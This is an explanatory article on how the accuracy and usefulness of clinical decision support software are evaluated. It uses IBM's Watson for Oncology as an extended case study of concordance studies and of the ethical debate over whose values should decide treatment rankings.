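# Automated clinical decision support: when its treatment rankings and triage advice can be trusted

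## What clinical decision support is and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical decision support is software that helps someone make a medical decision by giving information or advice specific to the patient. The user is usually a doctor or nurse, though some systems now advise patients directly. A hospital might run one program that warns when two prescribed drugs could interact harmfully, another that estimates each inpatient's chance of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and another that proposes cancer treatments. Clinicians commonly use these programs inside the electronic medical record, as Sutton, Pincock and colleagues describe in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (2020).

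Triage software rates how urgently a patient needs care. A risk score estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death within a month. An alert appears when the patient's record meets a condition that the designers chose, and a treatment recommender names a therapy or ranks several. *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a literature review on chronic disease, adds referral advice and prompts for further monitoring. The categories overlap, since many alerts are risk scores with a cut-off. They differ in how much of the decision the designers have made in advance. A clinician who sees a risk score of 12% still has to judge whether that is high. With an alert, the designers have already made that judgement, and with a treatment ranking, they have also decided which outcomes matter most.

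*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* cites earlier summaries that found clinical decision support, on average, modestly improved adherence to guidelines and modestly reduced illness. Some individual trials found large gains in adherence, others found little or no change, and some reported unintended harm.

### Rules, fitted models and language models

The oldest way to build such a system is to write medical knowledge as rules. An expert might specify that if a patient's kidney function is below a certain level and the doctor orders a certain antibiotic, the system should warn about the dose. A program called an inference engine then applies the rules to each patient's data. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems to Enhance Adherence*, a review of systems for chronic disease, found that logical rules and decision trees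 were the most common formats.

These "expert systems" spread in the 1970s and 1980s. MYCIN dealt with bacterial infections in hospital patients, Internist-1 and QMR with internal medicine, PUFF with lung disease and ONCOCIN with cancer. The systems' quality depended much more on the knowledge that experts supplied than on the mechanism that applied it, according to *Clinical decision support system RHINA in the diagnosis and treatment*. People could inspect that knowledge and rewrite any rule they found to be wrong.

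A second approach fits a model to past records. Developers collect training data (past cases with known outcomes), and an algorithm searches for the formula that best reproduces those outcomes. In logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the formula is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where the x's are facts about the patient, such as age or blood pressure, and fitting means choosing a and the b's. Deep-learning models replace the short sum with many layers of weights, which lets them take images as input. In both cases the relation between data and risk comes from the records, along with whatever habits and errors the records contain.

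The newest systems use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. They accept a case in ordinary prose and can answer at any length, which makes them harder to test. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs and that the phrasing of a prompt can change performance. Developers also seldom disclose all of the training text, so a published case report used as a test may already have been part of it. McKinney, Vu and colleagues recommend running each case repeatedly and using a locked version of the model.

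### From one patient's record to a piece of advice

Many human choices determine how a patient's data is turned into advice, as a kidney model from Toronto shows. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes this system, which is for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine drains poorly. Some cases resolve without treatment and others need surgery. Doctors usually follow these infants with an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may add invasive tests that involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The team wanted to use early scans to tell which infants would need surgery.

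When the system assesses a new infant, it in effect compares her with the 294 children the developers selected. Those children contributed 1,643 kidney observations, most from boys and most from children under two. If she differs from that group, the fitted formula may not suit her. The developers also chose the inputs, which were two still ultrasound images of the kidney, one lengthwise and one in cross-section, so the system does not use her symptoms or blood tests.

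The target, the quantity the model was built to predict, was whether her chart would eventually record an operation to relieve an obstruction. That is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for whether she had a dangerous obstruction. If surgeons in the past operated on kidneys that would have recovered without surgery, those operations counted as correct answers when the model was fitted.

The model computes a probability from her scan, and someone must choose the threshold at which it raises a flag. The clinicians here agreed to aim for detecting 90% of obstructed kidneys because missing an obstruction would be particularly harmful. A lower threshold would catch more obstructions but also flag more infants who need nothing. The designers then chose to display the probability of surgery, the two images, and a heat map of the regions that most influenced the result. Other systems present advice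 more forcefully. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* distinguishes active alerts, which require the user to act on them, from passive ones, which do not. Depending on the clinic's system, the same scan could therefore produce an alert that interrupts the clinician or a number that goes unread.

### Measures of accuracy

A hypothetical system screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is 90%, so it also flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

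Now move the system, unchanged, to a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill.

| | 50 of 1,000 ill | 10 of 1,000 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy and flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 855 | 891 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 7% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns, yet a nurse in the second clinic would find that about 13 alarms in 14 are false. The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who are ill, is

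positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is a poor measure when illness is rare. The hypothetical system scores 89.5% in the first clinic, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 95% there while missing every sick patient.

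All these figures depend on the threshold. To describe a model without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, a woman with a near-certain cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%, but the AUROC would not change.

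Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will turn out to have the condition. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied, and it underestimated risk across almost the whole range. Its predictions were good for comparing one woman's risk with another's, but a doctor who used them to tell a woman her own risk would often have given too low a figure.

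Neither measure settles whether anyone should use the model, because that depends on the cost of each kind of error. The women in the ADNEX study were all due for surgery, and the decision was between an advanced and a conservative operation. Clinicians often recommend advanced surgery from a risk of 10% upward. That threshold implies a willingness to perform up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a woman with cancer. Van Calster and colleagues put this trade-off into a quantity called net benefit:

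net benefit = (true alarms / all patients) − (false alarms / all patients) × t / (1 − t)

where t is the threshold. At 10%, ADNEX gave 414 true and 164 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would have scored 0.43 by the same formula. So the model helped, but by less than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest, because nearly half of these women had cancer and the threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary operation.

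Specialists disagree about alternatives such as the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number. McKinney and colleagues consider it useful for rare conditions. Van Calster and colleagues warn against it because it doesn't count the patients whom a system correctly identifies as healthy. Their objection seems stronger in medicine, because a good test should also spare healthy people biopsies.

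### Predicting an outcome and predicting what treatment would change

An accurate risk estimate can still be the wrong number for choosing a treatment. An ordinary risk score estimates how often an outcome occurs among similar patients under the care they have usually received. Choosing a treatment requires estimates of the patient's risk with the treatment and her risk without it. The difference between these two risks is the treatment effect.

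van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from New Zealand, where researchers fitted the PREDICT model to the records of over 400,000 primary-care patients. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Change only the medication entry to "no" and the risk drops to 8%. Nobody should conclude that she ought to stop her tablets. Doctors had probably prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include and which itself raises the risk. Both percentages may describe their groups correctly. They compare different people, though, and the decision concerns one person under two courses of action.

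Leaving treated patients out of the data does not help, because doctors had reasons for not treating the others. Data from treated patients alone do not show what would happen without treatment. In a review that van Geloven and colleagues cite, all 58 studies of death risk on heart-lung support included only patients who received it, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Ignoring treatment altogether can make risk look too low. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when they consider statins, estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from data in which some patients began statins during follow-up. A person's estimated risk may be low because similar people later got the drug. This distortion, called confounding by treatment, arises because recorded outcomes already reflect the care that patients received.

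More data of the same kind will not remove the problem. Randomized trials avoid it because chance assigns the treatment, but they are often small and admit a narrow range of patients. Researchers who use ordinary records need causal methods and data on the factors that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues find that developers of prediction models seldom apply such methods.

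### Stages of testing

In the easiest test, developers set aside some of their cases, fit the model on the rest, and then check it on the held-out cases. This shows whether the model has captured a pattern or only memorized its training cases. It cannot show how the model performs on other scanners, other populations or next year's patients, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training data. Leakage can also inflate the measured accuracy. McKinney and colleagues describe a sepsis test in which the input already includes the antibiotics that doctors ordered once they suspected the infection.

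External validation tests the finished model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. The ADNEX figures above, including the shortfall in predicted cancers, come from such a test. The developers used patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the test used women recruited between 2015 and 2019. A good result at one outside hospital does not guarantee a good result at another. The data are also usually complete by the time researchers analyze them, whereas *TRIAGE*, a paper on standards of evidence for clinical AI, stresses that live care involves missing information, time pressure and interruptions.

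In a silent trial, the system processes data from live patients, but clinicians do not see its output. Kwong and colleagues ran one with the kidney model between August and December 2020. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on held-out data to 0.50 in the trial, and it flagged every kidney. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the failure occurred because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After retraining, it reached 0.91 on a further 711 kidney observations. However, specificity at the chosen threshold was 54%, and only 75 of those observations came from kidneys that went on to surgery, so about one flag in five was correct.

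Held-out data could hardly have exposed the format problem. However, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running cannot establish whether the system saves time or changes decisions, because nobody acts on the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUROC or similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients on site, and no formal guidelines existed.

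A randomized trial can show whether patients do better with the software. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole hospitals to use the model or continue as before, then comparing patient outcomes. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the software and the people who use it, at the participating sites and with the version tested. It may not explain a poor result, and a good result may not hold at a hospital with different staff or routines. Deaths matter most to patients but have many causes besides the software, so researchers may choose an endpoint that is easier to attribute to it, such as the number of lesions found. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) reported positive primary results. That rate is encouraging, but trials with disappointing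 results may be less likely to be published.

*Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations which found that fewer than 10% of the AI devices cleared for sale in the United States had support from prospective clinical trials. Among programs that read images of the eye, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomized trial for LumineticsCore, silent testing for SELENA+ and no peer-reviewed evidence for DeepDee.

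### Trust and reliance

Advice from a decision support system affects patients mainly when someone acts on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior, what the person does with the output. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A nurse may trust a system but have no time to open it, and a junior doctor may doubt its advice but follow it because the hospital requires that. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do, a point that *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) makes about research on AI systems that explain their output.

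Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call reliance "appropriate" only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

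A hypothetical example shows why this can't be judged from the overall success rate. A system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 90. One doctor accepts all the advice and is right 90 times. Another rejects nine of the ten errors but also nine correct answers, and is also right 90 times. Then a change in the hospital's data reduces the system's correct answers to 60 in 100. The first doctor is now right only 60 times, while the second, who still accepts nine-tenths of the correct advice and rejects nine-tenths of the errors, is still right 90 times.

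To tell such people apart, researchers need to know, for each case, whether the advice was right and what the person did with it, and preferably what the person thought before seeing it. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics of this kind. Twenty tested novices, so their results may not hold for experienced clinicians.

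## Watson for Oncology: whose values decide which treatment ranks first

Watson for Oncology was a program that IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s to help doctors choose cancer treatments. A doctor or nurse entered the details of a case, and the program returned a ranked list of therapies. By 2018 IBM was offering recommendations for 13 cancers and counted 230 hospitals worldwide as users, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). IBM no longer sells it, but the dispute it started over whose values should decide the ranking is unresolved. Different treatments can be best for different patients, so a program that ranks one first needs a standard for what counts as best, and someone has to choose that standard.

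### How the program produced its ranking

IBM named Watson for Oncology after the computer that beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, describes the oncology product as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning, a more traditional design than its promoters suggested when they spoke of a machine that could learn and reason. Its core was knowledge that experts had compiled, mostly from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (an alliance of US cancer centers) and the experience of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

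The program started with facts about the patient, which it extracted from the medical record or staff typed in. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports that the breast cancer module alone held 270 attributes, including family history, other illnesses, genetic findings and earlier treatments. The software compared the case with training cases that defined the right answers, and it searched journals and guidelines for evidence that fitted the patient.

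Watson then sorted therapies into three groups: green for recommended, yellow for consideration and red for not recommended. It ordered them by statistics on disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. For each option, a doctor could look up the toxic effects, supporting articles picked by Memorial Sloan Kettering clinicians, and other articles found by the software. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela reproduce a description of this screen in *Ethics of medical AI* and note that hospitals could adapt the program to local guidelines and drug supplies.

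### Invented patients and unsafe advice

In July 2018 the medical news site STAT published internal IBM slides about the program's errors in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. According to the article, IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health had presented the slides the previous summer, while the company was promoting the product to hospitals. According to the slides, the errors came mostly from the program's training. IBM engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had trained it on a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients, using recommendations from a few specialists for each type of cancer.

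IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date. Morris (2018) added in *Fortune* that no patients were harmed. That may be right, since oncologists who noticed a dangerous suggestion would have ignored it, but it is hard to check because a patient who does badly on an inferior drug can look much like one who does badly on the best drug. IBM's public description of the training is harder to reconcile with the slides. According to Advisory Board, the company said the recommendations were based on data from real patients, and OncLive, a magazine for cancer specialists, lists patient records among the material that Memorial Sloan Kettering supplied. The program may have used real records for some purpose while invented cases defined the right answers.

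Invented cases let designers cover rare combinations of illness that a hospital might see once in ten years, and they avoid some of the confounding by treatment that affects ordinary records. But an invented patient has no outcome, so nobody can find out whether she lived longer on the drug that the specialist chose for her. The prediction target was the specialist's choice, so such training could at best produce a good imitation of a few doctors in New York.

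The commercial decline had several causes. A separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston ended in 2016 after the center had spent $62 million on it. According to OncLive, a University of Texas audit found that the tool could not connect to the hospital's new record system and so relied on outdated drug protocols and trial data. Denmark's leading hospital, Rigshospitalet, tried Watson for Oncology in 2017 and decided against it. Many US hospitals that used the program did not pay to connect it to their records, so physicians had to enter each case by hand. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

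### Why agreement with doctors became the test

Researchers mostly judged Watson by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the doctors' own choice. A hospital could measure this cheaply within weeks by entering last year's cases. Finding out whether one cancer treatment is better than another requires following patients for years, and for many combinations of tumor, age and other illness, no trial has settled the answer. IBM used concordance percentages in its marketing, arguing that a program that agrees with physicians leaves them free to concentrate on care.

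Agreement rates varied widely. An Indian study that disclosed IBM funding found agreement in 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers. An early Thai study with IBM employees among its authors found 83% overall, while some Korean hospitals found about 40%. Across the 26 studies in the 2026 review, agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%.

Part of this variation comes from how concordance was counted. In many of the studies, a case was concordant if the doctors' treatment appeared anywhere in the green or yellow groups. Longer lists therefore make concordance more likely, and a program that colored every known therapy yellow would score 100%. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) point out in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* that versions also changed between studies, and that many papers did not specify which one was tested.

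They also use four imaginary hospitals to illustrate a more basic problem: the concordance rate measures how often the program and the doctors agree, not whether either is right. In the first hospital, both choose the best available treatment, so the rate is high but the program tells the doctors nothing new. In the second, both choose a poor treatment, and the high rate gives everyone false confidence. The rate is equally low in the other two hospitals. In the third, the program is right and the doctors are wrong, so patients would benefit if the doctors followed its advice. In the fourth, the doctors are right and the program is wrong.

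Di Nucci and colleagues point out that a program must sometimes disagree with doctors to improve on them, so perfect agreement would rule out any improvement in the choice of treatment. They think agreement can still support a more modest claim, that the program does work of similar quality for less money. Even this seems doubtful to the extent that doctors keep checking each recommendation, as they should, because checking uses up the time the program was supposed to save.

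Doctors often disagreed with Watson because of local custom. When Danish oncologists tested it on 31 virtual patients, roughly a third of its recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. The Danish doctors thought the program gave too much weight to US studies, some of which they would have discarded. Someone had decided how far to trust each kind of study, but users could not see that judgment, just as they could not see the separate judgment about what patients want.

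One study appeared to link agreement with Watson to longer survival. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, retrospectively studied 235 people with stomach cancer in Qingdao, China. Their doctors' treatment agreed with Watson's green or yellow options in 128 cases (54.5%). Those patients survived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for cancer stage and two other tumor characteristics, the death rate in the concordant group was still about 37% of that in the other group.

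The 14-month difference in survival does not show that Watson's advice prolonged life. More of the concordant patients had early cancers (21% were in stage I or II, against 8% of the others), and adjusting for broad stages may not remove all of that difference. Also, 55 of the 107 discordant patients had received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a combination common in East Asia that Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research that found it similarly safe and effective. If so, it can hardly explain why these patients died sooner. If Watson had included it, concordance would have risen to 77.9% with no change in any patient's care.

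Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, proposed checking Watson's advice against clinical guidelines. Guidelines are a firmer standard than one hospital's habits because the panels that write them have to state their evidence. However, guidelines differ between countries, and the panels also have to decide how much toxicity a longer life is worth.

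### The blinded comparison in Thailand

Doctors who know which recommendation came from a machine may favor the one from a colleague. Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to remove that bias at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They used the cases of patients treated for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018, whose doctors had chosen treatments without seeing Watson's advice. Trained nurses entered the cases into Watson, and an oncologist checked the entries. The researchers then paired each doctor's treatment with one of Watson's green (recommended) options, which gave 313 pairs. If the two differed, a panel of senior oncologists from the hospital rated both without knowing which was Watson's.

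| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same treatment (panel did not review it) | 166 |
| Different but equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, doctor's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctor's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The paper's abstract emphasizes that 70% of Watson's options were identical to the doctors' treatments or acceptable alternatives. In the same data, the panel rejected Watson's option in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctor's in 47 (15%). The gap was widest in lung cancer, where Watson's option alone was unacceptable 19 times and the doctor's alone 4 times. In breast cancer the counts were nearly equal, at 18 and 15.

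Blinding dealt with favoritism, but every panel member worked at the hospital, and "acceptable" meant that a treatment complied with the hospital's own practice. This probably made Watson look worse than a neutral panel would have. The study also favored Watson by including only cases for which its options were available in Thailand and by counting a match with any green option as identical. IBM Watson Health employees co-wrote the paper. Their involvement does not invalidate the counts, some of which are unflattering to Watson, but it may have influenced which figures the abstract put first.

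The panel's notes on individual cases reveal more than the totals. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, the panel rejected Watson's chemotherapy as too toxic at that age. In another lung cancer case, the panel preferred Watson's drug because it was more affordable. A 70-year-old with stage IV lung cancer had received palliative radiation, which aims to relieve symptoms, while Watson's option was chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that restricts a tumor's blood supply. The panel judged the radiation unacceptable because the patient "should receive chemotherapy". The published example does not record what the patient wanted. If the patient had declined chemotherapy after a proper discussion, the study would have counted the doctor's decision to respect that wish as an error.

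### The study in which doctors changed their minds

Manipal Hospitals in India tested whether Watson affected treatment decisions. A tumor board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together, considered 1,000 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer between 2016 and 2018. After seeing Watson's information, the board changed its decision for 136 of them (13.6%). The investigators attributed 55% of the changes to recent evidence for newer treatments, 30% to more personalized alternatives, and 15% to genetic and other patient data and evolving clinical experience.

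IBM Watson Health and its partners presented the result at a large US cancer conference in 2019. In *As IBM Moves Forward, Study Finds Promise in Watson Health Decision-Making* (Spike, 2019), IBM's Mehool Patel calls about 14% a large share of patients, particularly at hospitals considered expert centers in their country. Shridar Ganesan, an oncologist at Rutgers with no stated role in the study, told OncLive it was unclear whether the changes were for the better.

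Ganesan's objection seems decisive against any claim that the advice benefited patients. The Indian study shows that doctors took the advice seriously, which concordance alone cannot show, but persuasive bad advice would also have changed their decisions. There was apparently no comparison group in which the board reconsidered its cases without Watson, or with another oncologist's opinion, and a second discussion alone might have changed some decisions. To know whether the 136 patients benefited, someone would have had to follow them, or at least ask an independent panel to rate the old and new plans blind. The Indian study included no such rating, and although the Bangkok study did use blind ratings, its doctors did not see Watson's advice.

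A US study has a similar gap. Without Watson, oncologists who did not specialize in breast cancer chose its "recommended" options in 75.5% of cases. With Watson, they chose either "recommended" or "for consideration" options in 95.3%. The second figure covers a wider category, so the difference overstates the change. The difference also measures movement toward Watson's choices, which is an improvement only if those choices were right.

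### An example with two treatments

Even if Watson had been right about every medical fact, its ranking could still have put the wrong treatment first for a particular patient. Suppose a patient must choose between treatment A, which gives 30 months of life with severe side effects, and treatment B, which gives 24 months with mild ones. A ranking by survival would put A first because it gives six more months.

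Now ask how much she values the months. She considers a month on B to be worth 0.9 of a month in full health, so B gives her 24 × 0.9 = 21.6 healthy months. Let q be the worth of a month on A. Then A gives her 30 × q, and A comes first only if

30 × q > 21.6, that is, q > 0.72.

If she could still enjoy most of her days on A and sets q at 0.8, A is worth 24 healthy months and ranks first. If the side effects would keep her in bed and she sets q at 0.6, A is worth 18 and ranks below the alternative. Two women with the same tumor, age and test results could set q this differently, so the program could not work out a patient's q from more medical data.

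The threshold also depends on the evidence. Suppose the 30 months came from a US trial that Danish oncologists distrust, and they expect 27 months instead. Then q has to exceed 21.6 / 27 = 0.80, so the woman who set it at 0.8 would have no preference. A judgment about which studies to trust can therefore reverse the order, as a judgment about side effects can.

The calculation is a simplification. It treats months as interchangeable, but a patient whose daughter will marry in 26 months may accept a great deal of suffering to be there. It also uses averages, but some people would prefer a small chance of living for many years to a reliable two years. Still, it shows that comparing 30 months with 24 is enough to decide between the treatments only for someone who values every month of life equally, however she spends it.

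### McDougall's argument

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used Watson as the test case for this problem in *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019). She starts from shared decision making, the widely accepted ideal for medical choices in Western health care. The doctor contributes knowledge of the illness and the treatments, the patient contributes her goals and circumstances, and they decide together. In some versions, the doctor also helps the patient examine her goals. In all of them, the doctor neither decides for the patient, as under the older paternalism, nor leaves her to choose alone.

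McDougall argues that the best treatment depends partly on what a patient values, so it can differ between people in the same clinical situation. Watson ranked treatments by one fixed criterion, which she takes to be length of life. Patients did not choose that criterion, and nothing encouraged them or their doctors to see it as a choice. People may therefore take the top-ranked treatment as the correct answer, when it is only the answer for someone who wants to live as long as possible. McDougall concludes that such systems risk bringing back paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role. She wants "value-flexible" systems, whose ranking changes with the patient's priorities.

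McDougall argues that a patient's values should shape the ranking from the beginning. She does not think it is enough for doctor and patient to discuss the patient's wishes once they have the list, because the patient would then only be reacting to a finished ranking.

The premise about values is hard to dispute, as the arithmetic in the example with A and B shows, but the account of what Watson's ranking contained is less secure. Disease-free survival differs from length of life, because a drug can delay a cancer's return without postponing death. And if the training cases recorded what a few specialists preferred, their feelings about toxicity, cost and age also went into the ranking, in proportions that nobody wrote down. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that oncologists at a New Jersey cancer center found Watson's options for older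 women more aggressive than their own preferences, although the paper does not give the data. An oncologist who had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed with the program more often than colleagues did, but the difference was not statistically significant. This thin evidence suggests, if anything, that the ranking reflected one hospital's mixture of values, which strengthens McDougall's worry because a mixture is harder to disclose than a single criterion.

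Her claim about the finished list is partly a prediction about behavior, and she offers no data for it. Patients who see the survival and side effects of every option could in principle reorder the list themselves. Whether they would depends on how strongly people stick to the first option, how much the doctor explains, and whether the option they would prefer is on the list at all. OncLive reports that in focus groups with 46 cancer patients, 63% said they would be glad if their doctor consulted Watson. This finding shows acceptance of Watson but doesn't show whether the top-ranked option would have suited them.

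### Di Nucci's reply

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall in the same journal with *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He argues that she confuses AI with machine learning, underestimates how well machine learning can personalize medicine, and blurs the line between giving advice and making a decision.

The complaint about terminology has little bearing on McDougall's argument, which concerns ranking treatments by a fixed criterion and would apply equally to a printed table that sorted them by survival.

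Di Nucci's point about personalization is stronger, but it doesn't answer McDougall's criticism. He accepts that Watson must take account of personal wishes, and he thinks a system with so much computing power is better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. McDougall agrees that software could do this, and she asks designers to build such systems, but she was criticizing the product that hospitals were using. "Personalized" is also ambiguous. A program can fit a treatment to a patient's genes and test results without any information about whether she would trade six months of life for fewer side effects. Large data sets might show what similar patients chose in the past, but their own doctors' rankings may have influenced those choices.

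The key distinction is between advice and decision. On Di Nucci's view, Watson supplies evidence quickly and cheaply, and the doctor and patient then decide. Respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in preparing the advice. This works well for statements like "A gives 30 months and B gives 24", which are the same for everyone, but not for "A is better than B", which is also advice but can't be derived from the medical facts without deciding what the side effects are worth. Watson's output contained both kinds of statement, and its colors and ordering of treatments were judgments about which treatment was better.

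Di Nucci also observes that human doctors have always presented patients with ranked options, and that people tend to worry about a practice only once a machine takes it over. The comparison with existing practice is fair. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a 2026 survey, found that concerns about patient-centeredness and autonomy came up more often about doctors (11%) than about AI (6%). Some respondents said that doctors did not take their views seriously, while the complaint about AI was more often that it could not know their personal needs. Still, a patient can ask her doctor why he prefers A, and another doctor may prefer B, whereas a program used in 230 hospitals applies the same preference in all of them.

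He hopes that the "supposed neutrality of algorithms" can counter the pressure that doctors exert, though he acknowledges in a footnote that programmers may build in human bias. The later chapter by Di Nucci and colleagues comes somewhat closer to McDougall's view. They write that once IBM selects disease-free survival, a contested goal becomes the default, and that part of its appeal may be that it is easy to measure.

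He ends his article with the worry that if a program mixed the patient's values into its calculation, the advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical. This is reasonable, since a patient who sees only "B, recommended for you" cannot tell whether B ranked first because of the trials or because of an answer she gave on a form. But the worry fits poorly with his earlier claim that Watson was well placed to include such values. The program can also address it by displaying the medical estimates separately from the valuation, as the example does with 30 and q, so that anyone can change one and see how the order changes.

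### Debrabander and Mertes: a way to measure the effect

Neither side in this exchange had evidence about how the ranking affected patients' choices. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes propose a way to get some. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy (forming a choice based on one's own beliefs and goals) and practical autonomy (being able to act on it). They argue that the way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. A bold green label could lead a patient not to consider what she wants. If the knowledge base leaves out the treatment she would have wanted, she may never get the chance to choose it, even if she reflects carefully.

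Their empirical proposal draws on research into patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that explain options to patients. Researchers in that field measure value-congruence, or how well the chosen treatment matches what the patient said mattered to her. To test McDougall's prediction with this measure, researchers could record patients' priorities, randomly show some patients a survival ranking and others the same facts unranked, and compare how often each group's treatments match their priorities.

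This would be much more informative than concordance, but researchers would have to ask patients what they value before showing them a ranking, because seeing one may change their answers. Many patients do not yet know what the treatments are like at that point. A patient may also change her mind for good reasons during the consultation, and the measure would count that as a mismatch.

### Comparing the remedies

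The simplest remedy is to drop the ranking. The program would list A and B with their survival times and side effects, and the patient and doctor would compare them. This works well with two treatments, but with twelve, patients and doctors will want help, and the doctor may fall back on a private ranking that is no more visible than Watson's. Someone must still decide which treatments and outcomes appear, and some option has to come first on the screen. McDougall thinks a single recommendation would be worse than a ranking. The number of options also matters in US regulation, where the Food and Drug Administration has distinguished a list of options from a single recommendation.

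A second design keeps the ranking and lets users adjust the weights. In the example, the screen would have a slider for the worth of a month on each treatment, and A and B would swap ranks as q passed 0.72. This makes the value judgment visible and shows how close the choice is. Its weakness is that the sliders' starting positions decide the ranking for anyone who doesn't move them. If both start at 1.0, A leads by 30 to 24, and a busy doctor who leaves them there is using a survival ranking.

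The third approach is to ask about the patient's preferences before displaying any ranking. A doctor might ask how many months in full health would be as good as ten months on treatment A. An answer of seven gives q = 0.7 and puts B first by 21.6 to 21.0, while seven and a half puts A first by 22.5 to 21.6. This approach comes closest to meeting McDougall's demand that the patient's values drive the ranking. However, it takes time, and the ranking can depend on a difference of half a month, which few people could judge with confidence. There is only limited and mixed evidence that exercises to help patients clarify their values improve decisions. Preferences also change as an illness progresses, so the questions would have to be repeated.

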